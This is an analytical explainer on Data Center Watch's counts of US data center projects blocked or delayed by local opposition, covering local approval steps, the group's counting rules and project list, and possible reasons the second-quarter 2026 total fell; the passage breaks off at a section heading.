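# Local opposition to US data centers: the $68 billion that Data Center Watch counted as blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2026

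## What did Data Center Watch report, and who decides whether a data center is built?

Between April and June 2026, local opposition in the United States blocked or delayed at least 45 data center projects with a combined announced value of about $68 billion. The count, which Bloomberg reported on 21 September 2026, comes from Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks campaigns against data centers. Data centers are large buildings full of computers that run AI systems and most other online services. Data Center Watch calls a project blocked when a permit denial halts it or its developer withdraws it in response to local opposition, and delayed when its timeline has slipped but the developer is still seeking approval. The announced value is the publicly stated investment figure for a proposal, so the $68 billion measures planned investment rather than money already spent.

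According to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026), Data Center Watch also identified 843 opposition groups, with at least one in every state except Hawaii, and found that 30 state legislatures had introduced or adopted measures on siting, electricity or water. Developers fared worse in the first quarter, when at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion were blocked or delayed, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* summary.

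### Data Center Watch and 10a Labs

Data Center Watch describes itself as a boutique research firm and a research project of 10a Labs, and calls its work nonpartisan. In May, Fortune (2026) described its lead analyst, Miquel Vila, as a supply chain and political risk analyst at 10a Labs. The parent company works mainly on AI security. Its job advertisement, *AI Red Teamer*, describes an applied research and AI security company that offers threat intelligence (information about who is abusing AI systems and how) and red teaming (attacking a client's model on purpose to find its weak points). The advertisement mentions highly valued AI startups and some of the largest American corporations as clients. A profile on the recruitment site Startup Jobs, *10a Labs*, adds frontier AI labs, which build the most advanced models.

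Some of those clients probably need data centers themselves, but it is hard to tell whether, or in which direction, that affects the count. A company has some reason to find plenty of political risk if it sells research on the subject, and some reason not to embarrass AI labs if it serves them. Data Center Watch declined to judge the merits of the opponents' concerns in its first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, which covered events up to March 2025.

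Anyone can read that first report online, and it lists the stalled projects by name, place and value. Data Center Watch sells the later reports. It priced the one on the second quarter of 2025 at $2,500 and offered the one on the first quarter of 2026 in two versions: an eight-slide presentation for general readers, and an in-depth analysis with data on each project, at a price available on request. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026), an issue of Data Center Watch's free newsletter, announced that the report on the second quarter of 2026 was available for purchase. The newsletter covers new local and state restrictions in some detail. The count of projects reached the public mainly through Bloomberg, which had received the report from Data Center Watch, and through outlets that followed Bloomberg's story, including the Los Angeles Times and TechSpot. Readers who have not bought the report therefore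 cannot check the 45 projects one by one, as they can with the first report's list.

### What a large data center is

A data center houses racks of servers and the transformers, batteries, backup generators and cooling equipment that keep them running. Some cooling systems evaporate water, while closed-loop designs reuse the same water. The industry measures a site's size by the electric power it can draw, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, or 1,000 MW). Data Center Watch looked for projects above 50 MW when choosing which states to study for its first report. At full load, a 50 MW site uses about as much electricity as 40,000 American homes.

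Two data centers proposed in Virginia were each expected to cost $10 million per megawatt. DC Blox planned a 50 MW data center of up to 195,000 square feet near Richmond for $500 million, and Province Group proposed a 300 MW campus of about 1.5 million square feet in Midlothian for $3 billion. The biggest AI sites cost far more in total. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s Biggest Data Center Secures $11.6 Billion in Funding* reports that the startup Crusoe raised its funding for a Texas data center it is building for OpenAI to $15 billion, enough to expand the site from two buildings to eight. The 45 projects in the 2026 count average about $1.5 billion, which would buy some 150 MW at the Virginia rate. This is a loose guide, because the Virginia proposals date from 2024 and developers differ on whether their figures include the chips, which can cost more than the rest of the data center.

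AI has raised demand for data centers because companies need computing power for both training, which adjusts a model's internal numbers using enormous amounts of data, and inference, which is the work of answering users once the model is finished. Both run on specialized, power-hungry chips. A rack of ordinary servers might draw ten kilowatts, while a rack of recent AI chips can draw more than a hundred, nearly all of which turns into heat that the cooling system has to remove. Training also goes faster when thousands of chips sit close together and exchange data quickly, which favors very large campuses over scattered small buildings.

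Most of the demand comes from the hyperscalers, companies that run very large computing facilities, chiefly Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. One of their public arguments for building is that they need the data centers to get ahead of China in developing a technology that could change the world, according to *AI数据中心反对声浪高涨，美国680亿美元项目遭搁置* (2026), a summary of the Bloomberg story by the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网).

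### The approvals, in order

Whether they get them depends heavily on local officials. Towns, cities and counties control most land use in the United States, and Data Center Watch concluded in its first report that even a White House that favors data centers has limited control over local delays. The details vary by state, and developers run several steps at once. Many apply for power early because the wait for it can be the longest. But the usual order is roughly as follows.

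**Land.** A developer first secures a site, often by buying an option, the right to buy the land later on agreed terms, so that it doesn't own land it can't build on if the approvals fail. Only the landowner has to agree. Neighbors may not know about the project, since there is no public hearing and many projects have code names, such as Project Hercules in Appomattox County, Virginia, and Project Tango in Palm Beach County, Florida. Some developers have local officials sign nondisclosure agreements, which some states have begun to restrict, according to Data Center Watch. The company that will use the data center may also stay unnamed. When a developer sought to rezone 426 acres of Culpeper County, Virginia, for a $12 billion project, reports suggested only that the user might be Google or Meta.

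**Rezoning or a special use permit.** Zoning divides a locality into districts and lists what owners may build in each. Large, cheap tracts near power lines are often zoned for agriculture, which rarely allows a data center. The developer then usually has to request a rezoning, which changes the uses permitted on that land, or a special use permit, which allows a particular project in a district on stated conditions. The local government has wide discretion over a rezoning and can reject a complete and competent application because it does not want that kind of development there. It has less discretion over a special use permit, because it must judge the project against criteria in its own ordinance. The largest blocked project in Data Center Watch's first report was a $14 billion proposal in Arizona, which the developer Tract withdrew in May 2024 after residents pressed local authorities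 not to approve the rezoning.

**The planning commission.** The application goes first to a planning commission (in some cities a zoning commission), whose members are usually appointed by elected officials. Professional staff review the plans, and the commission holds a public hearing and votes. The hearing is often residents' first formal chance to speak. Data Center Watch found that small opposition groups most often used letter-writing campaigns and public comments at government meetings.

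But the commission's vote on a rezoning is generally only a recommendation. The Fort Worth Zoning Commission in Texas narrowly voted against a $750 million data center campus in July 2024, and the city council approved the zoning two months later. In Culpeper County, the planning commission unanimously rejected the $12 billion project in June 2024, and the county's elected board had not made a final decision by March 2025.

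**The elected council or county board** casts the deciding vote, normally after another public hearing. Powhatan County, Virginia, approved Province Group's 300 MW campus by three votes to two. In Matthews, North Carolina, developers pulled a project from an October agenda after the mayor, John Higdon, told them it faced unanimous defeat, Fortune (2026) reported in January. The project would have funded half the city's budget. Higdon said messages from the public were "999 to one against" and that any member who voted for the project would have lost office.

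Approval is not always final, because a newly elected board can reopen it. King George County, Virginia, approved a $6 billion Amazon project in December 2023. Early in 2024, a new board voted to renegotiate the agreement, and then to consider returning more than 500 acres of Amazon's land to agricultural use. Local opposition also doesn't always stop a project. Residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data center, according to Fortune, and construction began weeks later.

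Some states add an environmental review to these local decisions. In Hermantown, Minnesota, a proposed campus several times the size of the Mall of America was on hold at the start of 2026 while opponents disputed whether the city's review was adequate.

**The site plan.** Once the zoning permits a data center, the developer submits drawings that show where the buildings, roads, drainage, noise barriers and landscaping will go. Planning staff or the planning commission check them against written standards. The review, including any public hearing, is limited to whether the design meets those standards, not whether a data center belongs on the land. It can still delay or stop the project. After the council vote in Fort Worth, the developer still needed to get site plan approval and satisfy the city's water regulations, and opponents had promised to fight on both.

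**The grid connection.** The local electric utility studies whether its network can carry the new load and what it must build to serve it. A large site often needs a substation and new high-voltage lines. Opponents have little say in the utility's study, but the new equipment can need approvals of its own. A substation may need local land-use permission, and in many states a major transmission line may need approval from the public utility commission, the state body that regulates power companies. The public can usually comment before these decisions are made, and people who live miles from the data center may get involved.

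Disputes over even a small data center can last for years. In November 2022, the planning commission in Fairfax County, Virginia, indefinitely deferred Plaza 500, a $165 million Starwood Capital project. The company filed again in February 2024 and won initial approval from the county board that September. Opponents then focused on the substation and transmission lines that the utility, Dominion Energy, would have to build near homes. Residents raised their concerns again at a public hearing in December 2024, two years after the first deferral. Building a data center typically takes 12 to 18 months, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026).

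**Air permits.** Backup generators usually burn diesel, and some developers now plan gas-fired plants on site because they cannot get enough power from the grid soon enough. Both pollute the air, so the developer generally needs a permit, in most places from the state environmental agency, which applies the federal Clean Air Act. For a large source, the agency publishes a draft permit, takes written comments and may hold a hearing. Smaller sources can get a permit with little public notice. On-site generation may shorten a developer's wait for power, but TechSpot notes that it can create more opposition, especially if it uses natural gas.

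Responsibility for water is more divided. A city or regional utility decides whether it can supply the site. The developer may need a state permit to pump water from a well or river, or to discharge used cooling water into one. Filling wetlands can require a permit from the US Army Corps of Engineers, a federal agency.

### Why some sites skip the vote

A developer can avoid the steps most exposed to public opposition by choosing land already zoned for data centers, or for a broader category, such as light industry, that the local government interprets as including them. Planners call this by-right development. The developer needs no rezoning, so the planning commission holds no rezoning hearing and the council takes no discretionary vote. If the site plan meets the written standards, officials generally have to approve it, even if many people object. The developer still needs a grid connection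 and air and water permits.

DC Blox proposed a 50 MW data center in Henrico County, outside Richmond. The county's planning commission deferred the proposal in July 2024 over noise and appearance, and the company withdrew it that November. Three months later, DC Blox proposed a single-story building of 65,000 square feet, a third of the original floor area, on a part of the same property that needed no rezoning. Data Center Watch noted that the new design still required site plan approval and could provoke opposition again.

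Local governments can block data centers by rewriting their zoning rules. Officials in Peculiar, Missouri, announced in October 2024 that they would remove data centers from the city's zoning ordinance, which ended a $1.5 billion proposal by the developer Diode Ventures.

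## When does Data Center Watch count a project as blocked or delayed?

Data Center Watch set out its counting rules in its first report in 2025. Its public summaries of later reports give no definitions, so readers who haven't paid can't tell whether the $68 billion for the second quarter of 2026 follows the same rules. But the first report describes each of its 16 projects, and those descriptions show fairly well how the rules work and how much of the total depends on a few decisions about what to include.

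### Where the researchers looked

The first report covers only the 28 states that Data Center Watch chose because American hyperscalers had projects above 50 MW in planning or development there. It therefore leaves out any project blocked or delayed in the other 22 states. This lowers the total, though probably not by much, because most of the biggest proposals were likely in the states it covers.

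The 50 MW threshold applied to states, so smaller projects could count if they were in a qualifying state. At the $10 million per megawatt that developers quoted in Virginia, a $100 million proposal in Cascade Locks, Oregon, would come to about 10 MW, and the $165 million Plaza 500 in Fairfax County to about 16 MW. Projects also did not need to involve a hyperscaler. Amazon is the named developer of three of the 16 projects, while Google, Meta and Microsoft are not named as developers of any.

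The researchers gathered information on each project from local media, government filings, petitions, social media and official statements. The PDF edition of the report links to many of these sources, so readers can check the entries. For example, Data Center Watch based part of its account of Peculiar, Missouri, on a Facebook group and a Facebook post, along with articles in The Washington Post and The New York Times. The engineering consultancy Exponent (2025) wrote that human analysts compiled the report with the help of large language models. Data Center Watch warned that some figures were estimates and might change.

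Public sources miss some projects altogether. A developer who drops a plan while it still has a code name and a nondisclosure agreement may leave no public record, which again makes the total too low. Public sources may also overstate the role of local opposition, because a local paper will report on two hundred people at a council meeting but usually not on a bank that declines to lend.

The report gives its research timeline as May 2024 to March 2025, but it describes projects blocked or delayed over "the last two years", and the one in Cascade Locks ended in July 2023. The $64 billion therefore built up over about two years and is not directly comparable to a figure for a single quarter.

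### What counts as opposition

Data Center Watch defines opposition as efforts to obstruct construction of data centers or the infrastructure that powers them, such as transmission lines. This includes campaigns against particular projects, campaigns for restrictive zoning, and campaigns for new regulations, oversight or taxes that single out data centers and would make them more expensive to build or run. The researchers also included groups that work on related issues and might hinder data centers indirectly, for instance by opposing a new power plant.

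This definition is broad enough to count a group that wants stricter rules for data centers the same as one that wants none built. A group fighting a gas plant can also count, even if data centers are not its main concern. The breadth mostly affects the number of groups, which was 142 in 24 states in the first report. About 30% of them, or 42, were in Virginia. One coalition there had 41 member organizations, so the researchers seem to have counted each member separately, and perhaps the coalition as well.

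The groups range from a few neighbors with a Facebook page to local chapters of the Sierra Club, a national environmental organization with staff and money for lawsuits. So a rise in the number of groups is weak evidence of how many people are involved or how much influence they have.

### The definitions of blocked and delayed

Data Center Watch counts a project as blocked when a permit denial, or a withdrawal in response to local opposition, has definitively halted it. It counts a project as delayed when the developer is still seeking approval but the project has been disrupted by extended regulatory reviews, temporary permit denials, legal challenges, or opposition strong enough to make the developer change or postpone its plans.

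Taken literally, these definitions don't always require opposition. A permit denial counts whatever the reason, and a slow regulatory review counts even if nobody asked for it. The report's stated aim is narrower, to catalog projects whose trouble with permits or regulators was "primarily driven by organized activist groups". All 16 entries do mention people who objected.

If a developer revives a blocked project, Data Center Watch counts it as delayed. If a developer withdraws a project and then proposes a similar one at "a different but nearby location", Data Center Watch counts the new proposal as a distinct project. The report has no minimum length for a delay and doesn't explain when a delayed project should come off the list.

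### The 16 projects

The list below follows the report's order, with blocked projects first. The last column gives each project's status in March 2025, which has since changed for several of them.

| Project | Listed as | Announced value | Position in March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tract, Goodyear and Buckeye, Arizona | Blocked | $14 billion | Developer withdrew it in May 2024 |
| Diode Ventures, Peculiar, Missouri | Blocked | $1.5 billion | City acted to take data centers out of its zoning ordinance |
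| Provident Realty Advisors, Chesterton, Indiana | Blocked | $1.3 billion | Developer withdrew it in June 2024 |
| DC Blox, Henrico County, Virginia | Blocked | $500 million | Developer withdrew it, then announced a smaller plan |
| Headwaters Site Development, Catlett Station, Virginia | Blocked | $400 million | Developer withdrew it in July 2024 |
| Roundhouse Digital Infrastructure, Cascade Locks, Oregon | Blocked | $100 million | Port authority canceled it in July 2023 |
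| QTS and Compass, Prince William County, Virginia | Delayed | $24.7 billion | Opponents were challenging the rezoning in court |
| Culpeper Acquisitions, Culpeper County, Virginia | Delayed | $12 billion | County board had not decided |
| Amazon, King George County, Virginia | Delayed | $6 billion | New county board was renegotiating the old board's deal |
| Province Group, Powhatan County, Virginia | Delayed | $3 billion | County board had approved it |
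| Rock Creek, Fort Worth, Texas | Delayed | $750 million | City council had approved the zoning |
| Starwood Capital, Fairfax County, Virginia | Delayed | $165 million | State regulator was considering the power lines |
| GI Partners, Santa Clara, California | Delayed | $79 million | City council had approved it |
| Amazon, Warrenton, Virginia | Delayed | Undisclosed | Court had halted it for at least a year |
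| Provident Realty Advisors, Burns Harbor, Indiana | Delayed | Undisclosed | Developer had withdrawn its petition to revise the plan |
| Amazon, Manassas, Virginia | Delayed | Undisclosed | County board had postponed the hearing twice |

The six blocked projects add up to $17.8 billion and the seven delayed projects with known values add up to about $46.7 billion, for a total of about $64.5 billion. The other three delayed projects add nothing because nobody had disclosed their values. Data Center Watch rounded the two sums to $18 billion and $46 billion, which gives the $64 billion in the report's title.

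Two projects make up 60% of the $64.5 billion. Prince William Digital Gateway, the QTS and Compass campus, accounts for about 38% of the total, and Tract's project accounts for about 79% of the blocked value. The 13 projects with known values average almost $5 billion, but their median is $1.3 billion. Virginia has nine of the 16 projects and about 73% of the value.

So a decision about one large project can change the total more than all the decisions about small ones. Without Digital Gateway, the total would be about $39.8 billion. The quarterly figures for 2026 may depend less on single large projects because they cover many more projects, but the public summaries don't give individual projects' values. A project the size of Digital Gateway would make up more than a third of the $68 billion for the second quarter.

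Developers withdrew four of the six blocked projects, which were worth $16.2 billion, or about 91% of the blocked value. Headwaters, for example, pulled its application in Catlett Station before the planning commission held its hearing. The city of Peculiar blocked a fifth project by changing its zoning. In Cascade Locks, voters recalled two port officials who had supported the project, and the new board canceled it. None of the six ended with a plain permit denial, which is the first outcome listed in the definition.

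A withdrawn project counts as blocked only if the developer withdrew because of local opposition, so nearly all of the blocked value depends on a judgment about companies' reasons for withdrawing. Sometimes the reason is clear. In other cases a company could have had several reasons, and it may be more comfortable telling investors about local opposition than about weak demand.

### Developers who came back

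Residents had objected to Tract's $14 billion project over building height, noise and the strain on local resources. In August 2024, three months after withdrawing it, Tract announced a similar project in the Buckeye area, near the airport. This time, according to Data Center Watch, the company had talked to the authorities first and had the mayor's support.

Under the nearby-site rule, these are two projects, and the first still counts as blocked at its full value. That is defensible, since the residents succeeded in keeping those buildings away from their homes. But this count doesn't show how much computing capacity the country lost to opposition, since Tract lost only a site and about three months. If Data Center Watch had treated the second proposal as a relocation of the first, the $14 billion would have moved from blocked to delayed. The total would have stayed the same, but the blocked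 portion would have fallen from $17.8 billion to $3.8 billion.

The report's entries for the six large blocked projects all describe residents or organized groups who objected. These entries don't support Exponent's interpretation of the nearby-site rule, which was that several of the projects had faced no local opposition.

The rule can also make the total too high. If residents stop the second proposal as well, it goes on the list with its own value, even if the developer only ever wanted to build one data center. Something like this may have happened in Indiana. Provident Realty Advisors gave up its $1.3 billion project in Chesterton in June 2024, tried that summer to get a data center approved in neighboring Burns Harbor, and withdrew that petition in October. The list counts the two proposals separately. The report doesn't say whether one was meant to replace the other, and the second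 has no disclosed value, so any duplication would raise the number of projects but not the dollar total.

DC Blox's project in Henrico County is harder to reconcile with the rules. Data Center Watch lists it as blocked, but the company's second, smaller plan was for the same property as the first. If the second plan revives the old project, the project should count as delayed under the rules. If it is a new project, it doesn't fit the nearby-site rule very well, because Data Center Watch itself describes a revised project "on the same site".

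The report lists Provident's Burns Harbor project as delayed because the company planned to revise it, although Provident had withdrawn its petition and had not returned by March 2025. The report lists DC Blox's project as blocked, even though that company had already returned.

Reclassifying DC Blox as delayed would move only $500 million, or about 3% of the blocked value, to the delayed value. Data Center Watch still counts the full $500 million, even though a third of the original floor area may get built under the developer's smaller plan, so the figure overstates the investment that Henrico County lost.

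### Projects that officials had approved

The Santa Clara Planning Commission denied GI Partners a permit for a four-story data center in March 2024. The company appealed to the city council, which approved the project at the end of August. When Data Center Watch finished its research about six months after the approval, the project was moving ahead, around five months late.

Under Data Center Watch's definition, the developer of a delayed project is still seeking approval. The GI Partners project seems to be on the list because opposition delayed it in the past. If a past delay is enough, a project never leaves the list, even when its developer wins approval.

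Province Group's campus in Powhatan County, Virginia, is a more expensive example of the same problem. The planning commission deferred it in July 2024, and the county board approved it in October. Data Center Watch still listed it as delayed in March 2025, noting that the electric utility, Dominion Energy, would have to build a substation and power lines, which might cause more delays, and that activists were looking for other ways to stop the campus. These are reasons to expect a future delay, but the delay that had already happened lasted only about three months. The campus accounts for $3 billion of the total, or almost 5%.

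Local officials had approved seven of the ten delayed projects in some form before March 2025. Those seven account for $34.7 billion, more than half of the $64.5 billion. Three of the approvals had since faced serious opposition. Opponents were challenging Digital Gateway and Amazon's Warrenton project in court, and voters in King George County had elected a board that wanted to renegotiate with Amazon. It seems fair to call those three projects delayed, although a judge had dismissed one of the lawsuits against Digital Gateway in October 2024, a ruling the plaintiffs were appealing.

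The other four are Powhatan, Fort Worth, Plaza 500 and Santa Clara, which come to about $4 billion. Fort Worth still needed a site plan and Plaza 500 was waiting for a state decision on its power lines, so both could reasonably stay in the count. Removing all four would lower the total by about 6%.

### How the list values a project

The $79 million listed for Santa Clara is what GI Partners paid for the property. A four-story data center costs far more than the land under it, so this figure understates the investment. The land price for Amazon's site in Warrenton was also known, at $39 million for 42 acres, but Data Center Watch lists the investment there as undisclosed. The report doesn't explain why the two sites are treated differently.

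The total is too low because it leaves out undisclosed values, but it is hard to say by how much. Amazon planned 220,000 square feet in Warrenton. The DC Blox and Province Group proposals cost roughly $2,000 to $2,600 per square foot, and at that rate Warrenton would be worth around half a billion dollars, less than 1% of the total. Less information is available for the other two projects. The Manassas site covers 52 acres and Amazon wanted buildings up to 95 feet tall, so that project might be worth much more than Warrenton.

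Data Center Watch seems to have kept leaving these projects out in its report on the second half of 2025. The summary of that report, *Data center opposition has consolidated*, describes the total for the year as the sum of "publicly disclosed values". It gives that total as $152 billion in one place and at least $156 billion in another, and doesn't explain the difference.

On the other hand, the list counts a project's full value no matter how short the delay. The $3 billion in Powhatan counts the same as $3 billion that a developer has abandoned for good. Developers usually announce what a campus will cost at full size, so a delay to the first building puts the cost of the whole campus on the list. Campuses can take many years to reach that size, and some never do.

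This probably matters more than any of the classification problems, because about 72% of the value in the first report comes from delayed projects. Knowing how many months each project lost would help, but the list includes that figure for only a couple of them.

The count also leaves out data centers that nobody proposed because a local government had already ruled them out. Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month moratorium (a temporary halt to new projects) in August 2026 though it had received no proposal, according to Data Center Watch's newsletter. Independence County, Arkansas, imposed one until 2031 without a specific project in mind. If those places would otherwise have attracted a data center, opposition has had an effect that a list of stalled projects cannot measure.

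### The warning about causes

Data Center Watch warned near the top of its first report that attributing delays exclusively to local opposition and political risk "oversimplifies a complex landscape." It said that projects are also affected by factors such as infrastructure readiness, the utility's ability to supply power, economic incentives and the wider market, and that each case needs its own assessment.

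Data Center Watch was less careful in the summary just above that note, where it wrote that a "growing wave" of opposition had blocked or delayed the $64 billion of projects. Most news coverage has used similar language.

Several entries describe mixed causes. In Henrico County, both county staff and residents raised the concerns about noise and appearance that held up DC Blox, and staff would probably have raised them even if no residents had objected. In Cascade Locks, residents worried about electricity rates, but also about whether the developer was credible.

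Data Center Watch's second report, *125% Surge in Data Center Opposition*, covers late March to June 2025 and links the suspension of major projects in Minnesota and South Dakota partly to the loss of tax breaks. Campaigning for new taxes on data centers counts as opposition under the 2025 definition, but it is less clear that a legislature's decision to end their tax breaks should count too.

A project belongs on the list if it stalled, people opposed it, and the entry gives some reason to connect the two. This doesn't show that the project would have gone ahead without opposition. Showing that would require a comparison with similar projects that met no opposition, which the 2025 method doesn't include.

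### What is known about the 2026 counts

Data Center Watch's first report looked at 28 states, and by the first quarter of 2026 the group was reporting opposition groups in 49. Part of that increase could come from searching more states. TechSpot reports that Data Center Watch also began covering opposition in Europe, Australia, South Africa and elsewhere this year, though the $68 billion refers to projects in the United States.

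Moratoriums have also become more prominent. They aren't mentioned in the 2025 definitions, but Data Center Watch listed them with litigation and organized opposition among the causes of stalled projects that year. A moratorium can hold up every proposal in a county at once. It's unclear from the public summaries whether Data Center Watch then counts each proposal as delayed, even if no one had objected to it individually.

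Data Center Watch's first report gave separate figures for blocked and delayed projects, but its later summaries combine them. Some press coverage has lost the distinction. The Tom's Hardware article *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects* (Uko, 2026) used only "blocked" in its headline, although blocked projects made up just 28% of the value in the first report. In June, Fortune (2026) described the first-quarter projects as "delayed or cancelled", which is closer to Data Center Watch's categories, although a developer can revive a project classed as blocked.

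### Could the same project count twice?

Data Center Watch hasn't made public its rule for deciding which projects count in a given quarter. It could count every project that was stalled at any point in the quarter, or only the projects that became stalled during it. A project that was in trouble in March 2026 was quite likely still in trouble in May, so under the first rule it could be counted in both the first and second quarters.

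The choice makes a big difference when quarterly totals are added together. If the count included every project still in trouble, Digital Gateway would have added $24.7 billion to the total for each quarter it was in court. Over four quarters, that would come to almost $99 billion from one campus that nobody had canceled.

There are some hints that the 2026 reports count only new cases. TechSpot describes the 45 projects as part of the large developments that Data Center Watch "began tracking during the period", which would leave out anything already in its database. The fall from 75 projects to 45 also fits a count of new cases better than a count of all projects currently blocked or delayed. Delayed projects would stay in the latter count until their disputes ended, and it would be surprising if that many disputes had ended within three months.

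Other people have added the two quarters together. BriefTea's *US data center projects worth $200 billion stalled* briefly summarizes a Guardian opinion piece by the film director Adam McKay and Philip Eubanks, who heads the Climate Emergency Fund. It credits Data Center Watch with identifying at least 120 stalled projects in the first half of 2026, which is the sum of the quarterly counts, 75 and 45. Data Center Watch's newsletter lists a press headline about nearly $200 billion of projects, close to the two quarters' combined $198 billion. The researchers don't seem to have objected to adding the quarters, though listing the headline doesn't mean they endorse it.

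Even a count of new cases could include some projects twice. If a developer withdraws a proposal in February and revives it in May, the 2025 rules would class it as blocked in the first quarter and delayed in the second, so it could appear in both counts. The same might happen to a project that gets through a council vote in March and faces a lawsuit in June. If any projects appear in both quarters, fewer than 120 different projects stalled in the first half of 2026, and their combined value is below $198 billion.

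## Why was the second quarter of 2026 lower than the first, and what share of projects was affected?

Data Center Watch has released five sets of figures since 2025. Some of the periods overlap, so adding up the rows of this table would count some projects twice.

| Period | Blocked or delayed projects | Announced value | Average per project | Opposition groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First report (to March 2025) | 16 | $64 billion | $4.0 billion | 142 |
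| April to June 2025 | 20 | $98 billion | $4.9 billion | 188 |
| All of 2025 | 48 (reportedly) | $156 billion | $3.3 billion | 396 |
| January to March 2026 | 75 | $130 billion | $1.7 billion | 833 |
| April to June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | $1.5 billion | 843 |

The averages are probably a little low, because some projects, at least in the first report, had no disclosed value.

The row for all of 2025 is the least certain. Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE* mentions only "dozens" of projects and gives two totals for the year, $152 billion and $156 billion. The researchers seem to have settled on $156 billion, since they used it again in their next report, according to The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects in record first quarter* (2026).

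Rogelberg (2026) wrote in Fortune's *Data center hate is snowballing* that setbacks in the first three months of 2026 had already exceeded those of the whole previous year. The number of projects was higher, at 75 against a reported 48, but their value was $130 billion, or 83% of the previous year's $156 billion.

### From the first quarter to the second

Between the first and second quarters of 2026, the number of stalled projects fell by 40% and their announced value by 48%. The lower count accounts for about $52 billion of the $62 billion drop in value, because the second quarter's 45 projects would have been worth $78 billion at the first quarter's average of about $1.7 billion each. The remaining $10 billion or so came from the average falling to about $1.5 billion.

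Opposition itself doesn't seem to have weakened. The number of groups rose by about 1%, and Miquel Vila of Data Center Watch told Bloomberg that new groups were still forming and petition signatures still growing. According to TechSpot, one Change.org petition against a project in Tennessee drew more than 500,000 signatures during the quarter, over a third of all signatures on the platform then. TechSpot probably means signatures on data center petitions, because a total of 1.5 million would be very few for the whole site.

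Comparing the second quarter of 2026 with the same quarter of 2025 removes any seasonal effect. The number of stalled projects more than doubled, from 20 to 45, while their value fell by 31%, from $98 billion to $68 billion. Opponents may now be stopping smaller projects, or the researchers may be finding small projects they would once have missed. Chance could also play a part, because the 2025 figure covers only 20 projects and one campus the size of Prince William Digital Gateway would make up a quarter of the value.

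### Possible reasons for the fall

Data Center Watch didn't mention the fall in the newsletter issue announcing its second-quarter report, and doesn't explain it in its free material. Every explanation is therefore an inference, though some are better supported than others.

**The end of legislative sessions.** Most state legislatures meet from January into the spring, and Data Center Watch gave these sessions as one reason for the record first quarter. Lawmakers filed more than 300 data center bills in the first six weeks of 2026 and proposed statewide moratoriums in 14 states. Maine came within one House vote of a statewide ban. A developer might well pause a project while such a bill is pending, and the researchers could then count the project as delayed. In September, Data Center Watch noted that sessions had wound down during the second quarter, but it didn't connect this with the lower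 count.

The 2025 figures are evidence against a strong connection between the end of legislative sessions and the lower total. Sessions wound down in the same months that year, yet Data Center Watch's *Q2 2025 UPDATE* gave a total of $98 billion for the quarter, which was 63% of the value for the whole year. Legislators also kept working on data centers in the second quarter of 2026. Rogelberg reported that by mid-June, New York's legislature had passed a one-year pause on permits for large data centers.

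One possible reason for the drop is that developers proposed fewer data centers, leaving opponents less to stop. The best available evidence is *Giant data centers* (2026), an analysis of proposed sites above 100 MW by Uptime Institute, a data center research and standards organization. Worldwide, the power capacity of sites proposed in the first half of 2026 kept pace with 2025, but North America's share fell from 80% to 64%. If the worldwide pace was about the same, the capacity proposed in North America ran about a fifth below its 2025 pace.

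That is a considerable decline from 2025, but the half-year figure can't show whether proposals fell between the first quarter and the second. Opponents usually need months to stall a project, so a drop in proposals in the spring would mostly affect the counts for later in the year. Developers also had plenty of customers. Vacancy in the primary data center markets had fallen to 1.4%, according to *CBRE* (Vincent, 2026), an article about the property firm's market research.

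**Developers may be avoiding contested places.** Data Center Watch's newsletter linked to an E&E News article about developers thinking twice about Florida. Vincent mentioned local approvals alongside power and fiber-optic connections, and reported that Atlanta had overtaken Northern Virginia in data center construction. Because nine of the 16 projects in the first report were in Virginia, that shift could look like developers escaping opposition.

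But in 2025, Data Center Watch named Georgia and Indiana as the states where local campaigns were doing the most to reshape approvals. Developers have also met resistance after moving into rural areas. Vila told Rogelberg that residents there have little experience of large data centers, which makes public meetings heated and harder for developers and local politicians to manage. Avoiding contested areas may lower the count over several years, but it seems unlikely to have cut the number of stalled projects by 40% in three months.

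Restrictions adopted before any data center is proposed can lower the count because they leave no project to block or delay. Early resistance can have the same effect, and some residents organized on the mere rumor of a data center, according to the first-quarter report. In September, Data Center Watch called advance restrictions a new phase in data center politics and gave five recent examples. Three date from August, after the second quarter had ended. The other two are moratoriums in Superior, Wisconsin, on June 16 and in Santa Fe County, New Mexico, on June 30. All five came too late to lower the second-quarter count much, although earlier restrictions elsewhere might have lowered it.

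Reporting lag does not seem to explain the fall. Researchers who stop looking too soon will miss projects that stalled near the end of a quarter, but Data Center Watch seems to have had slightly more time to look for second-quarter cases than for first-quarter ones. It published its first-quarter report in the first half of June, nine to eleven weeks after the quarter ended, and gave its second-quarter report to Bloomberg almost twelve weeks after the end of June.

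A few very large campuses could account for the fall in value, but not for the 40% fall in the number of projects. The small decline in the average value per project means very little, because one more stalled project worth about $12 billion, like the one in Culpeper County, Virginia, would have raised the average to the first quarter's level. Raising the total to the first quarter's $130 billion would have taken another $62 billion, or two and a half campuses the size of Digital Gateway.

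The investor Kevin O'Leary is backing a $100 billion data center in Utah, according to Rogelberg. It can't be among the 45 projects counted in the second quarter at its full announced value, because together they total $68 billion. If opponents delay it in a later quarter, that quarter's total will be among the highest on record even if few other projects are blocked or delayed.

The number of opposition groups gives some reason to suspect that the first-quarter figures were inflated relative to other quarters. Data Center Watch counted 396 groups at the end of 2025, 833 at the end of March 2026, and 843 at the end of June. It would be strange for opponents to form more than 400 groups in one quarter and only 10 in the next, especially when Vila says that new ones keep appearing.

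The researchers may have searched more widely at the start of 2026. The groups they found covered 42 states in December and 49 in March. Data Center Watch also wrote that opposition was drawing in statewide organizations and national advocacy groups. Rogelberg mentions a coalition of 500 groups backed by Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and the NAACP. If the researchers counted that coalition's members separately, as they seem to have done with a smaller coalition in Virginia, that could account for most of the increase.

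A wider search would probably also have found more stalled projects, including some that had been in trouble for months. If the count includes only new cases, those projects would have raised the first-quarter count and then dropped out of the next one. This is speculative, because the free summaries don't describe how the search changed. But it would explain better than the alternatives why the numbers of groups and projects both jumped in the first quarter, and why the number of projects then fell while the number of groups stayed almost level.

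### Was the first quarter a structural shift?

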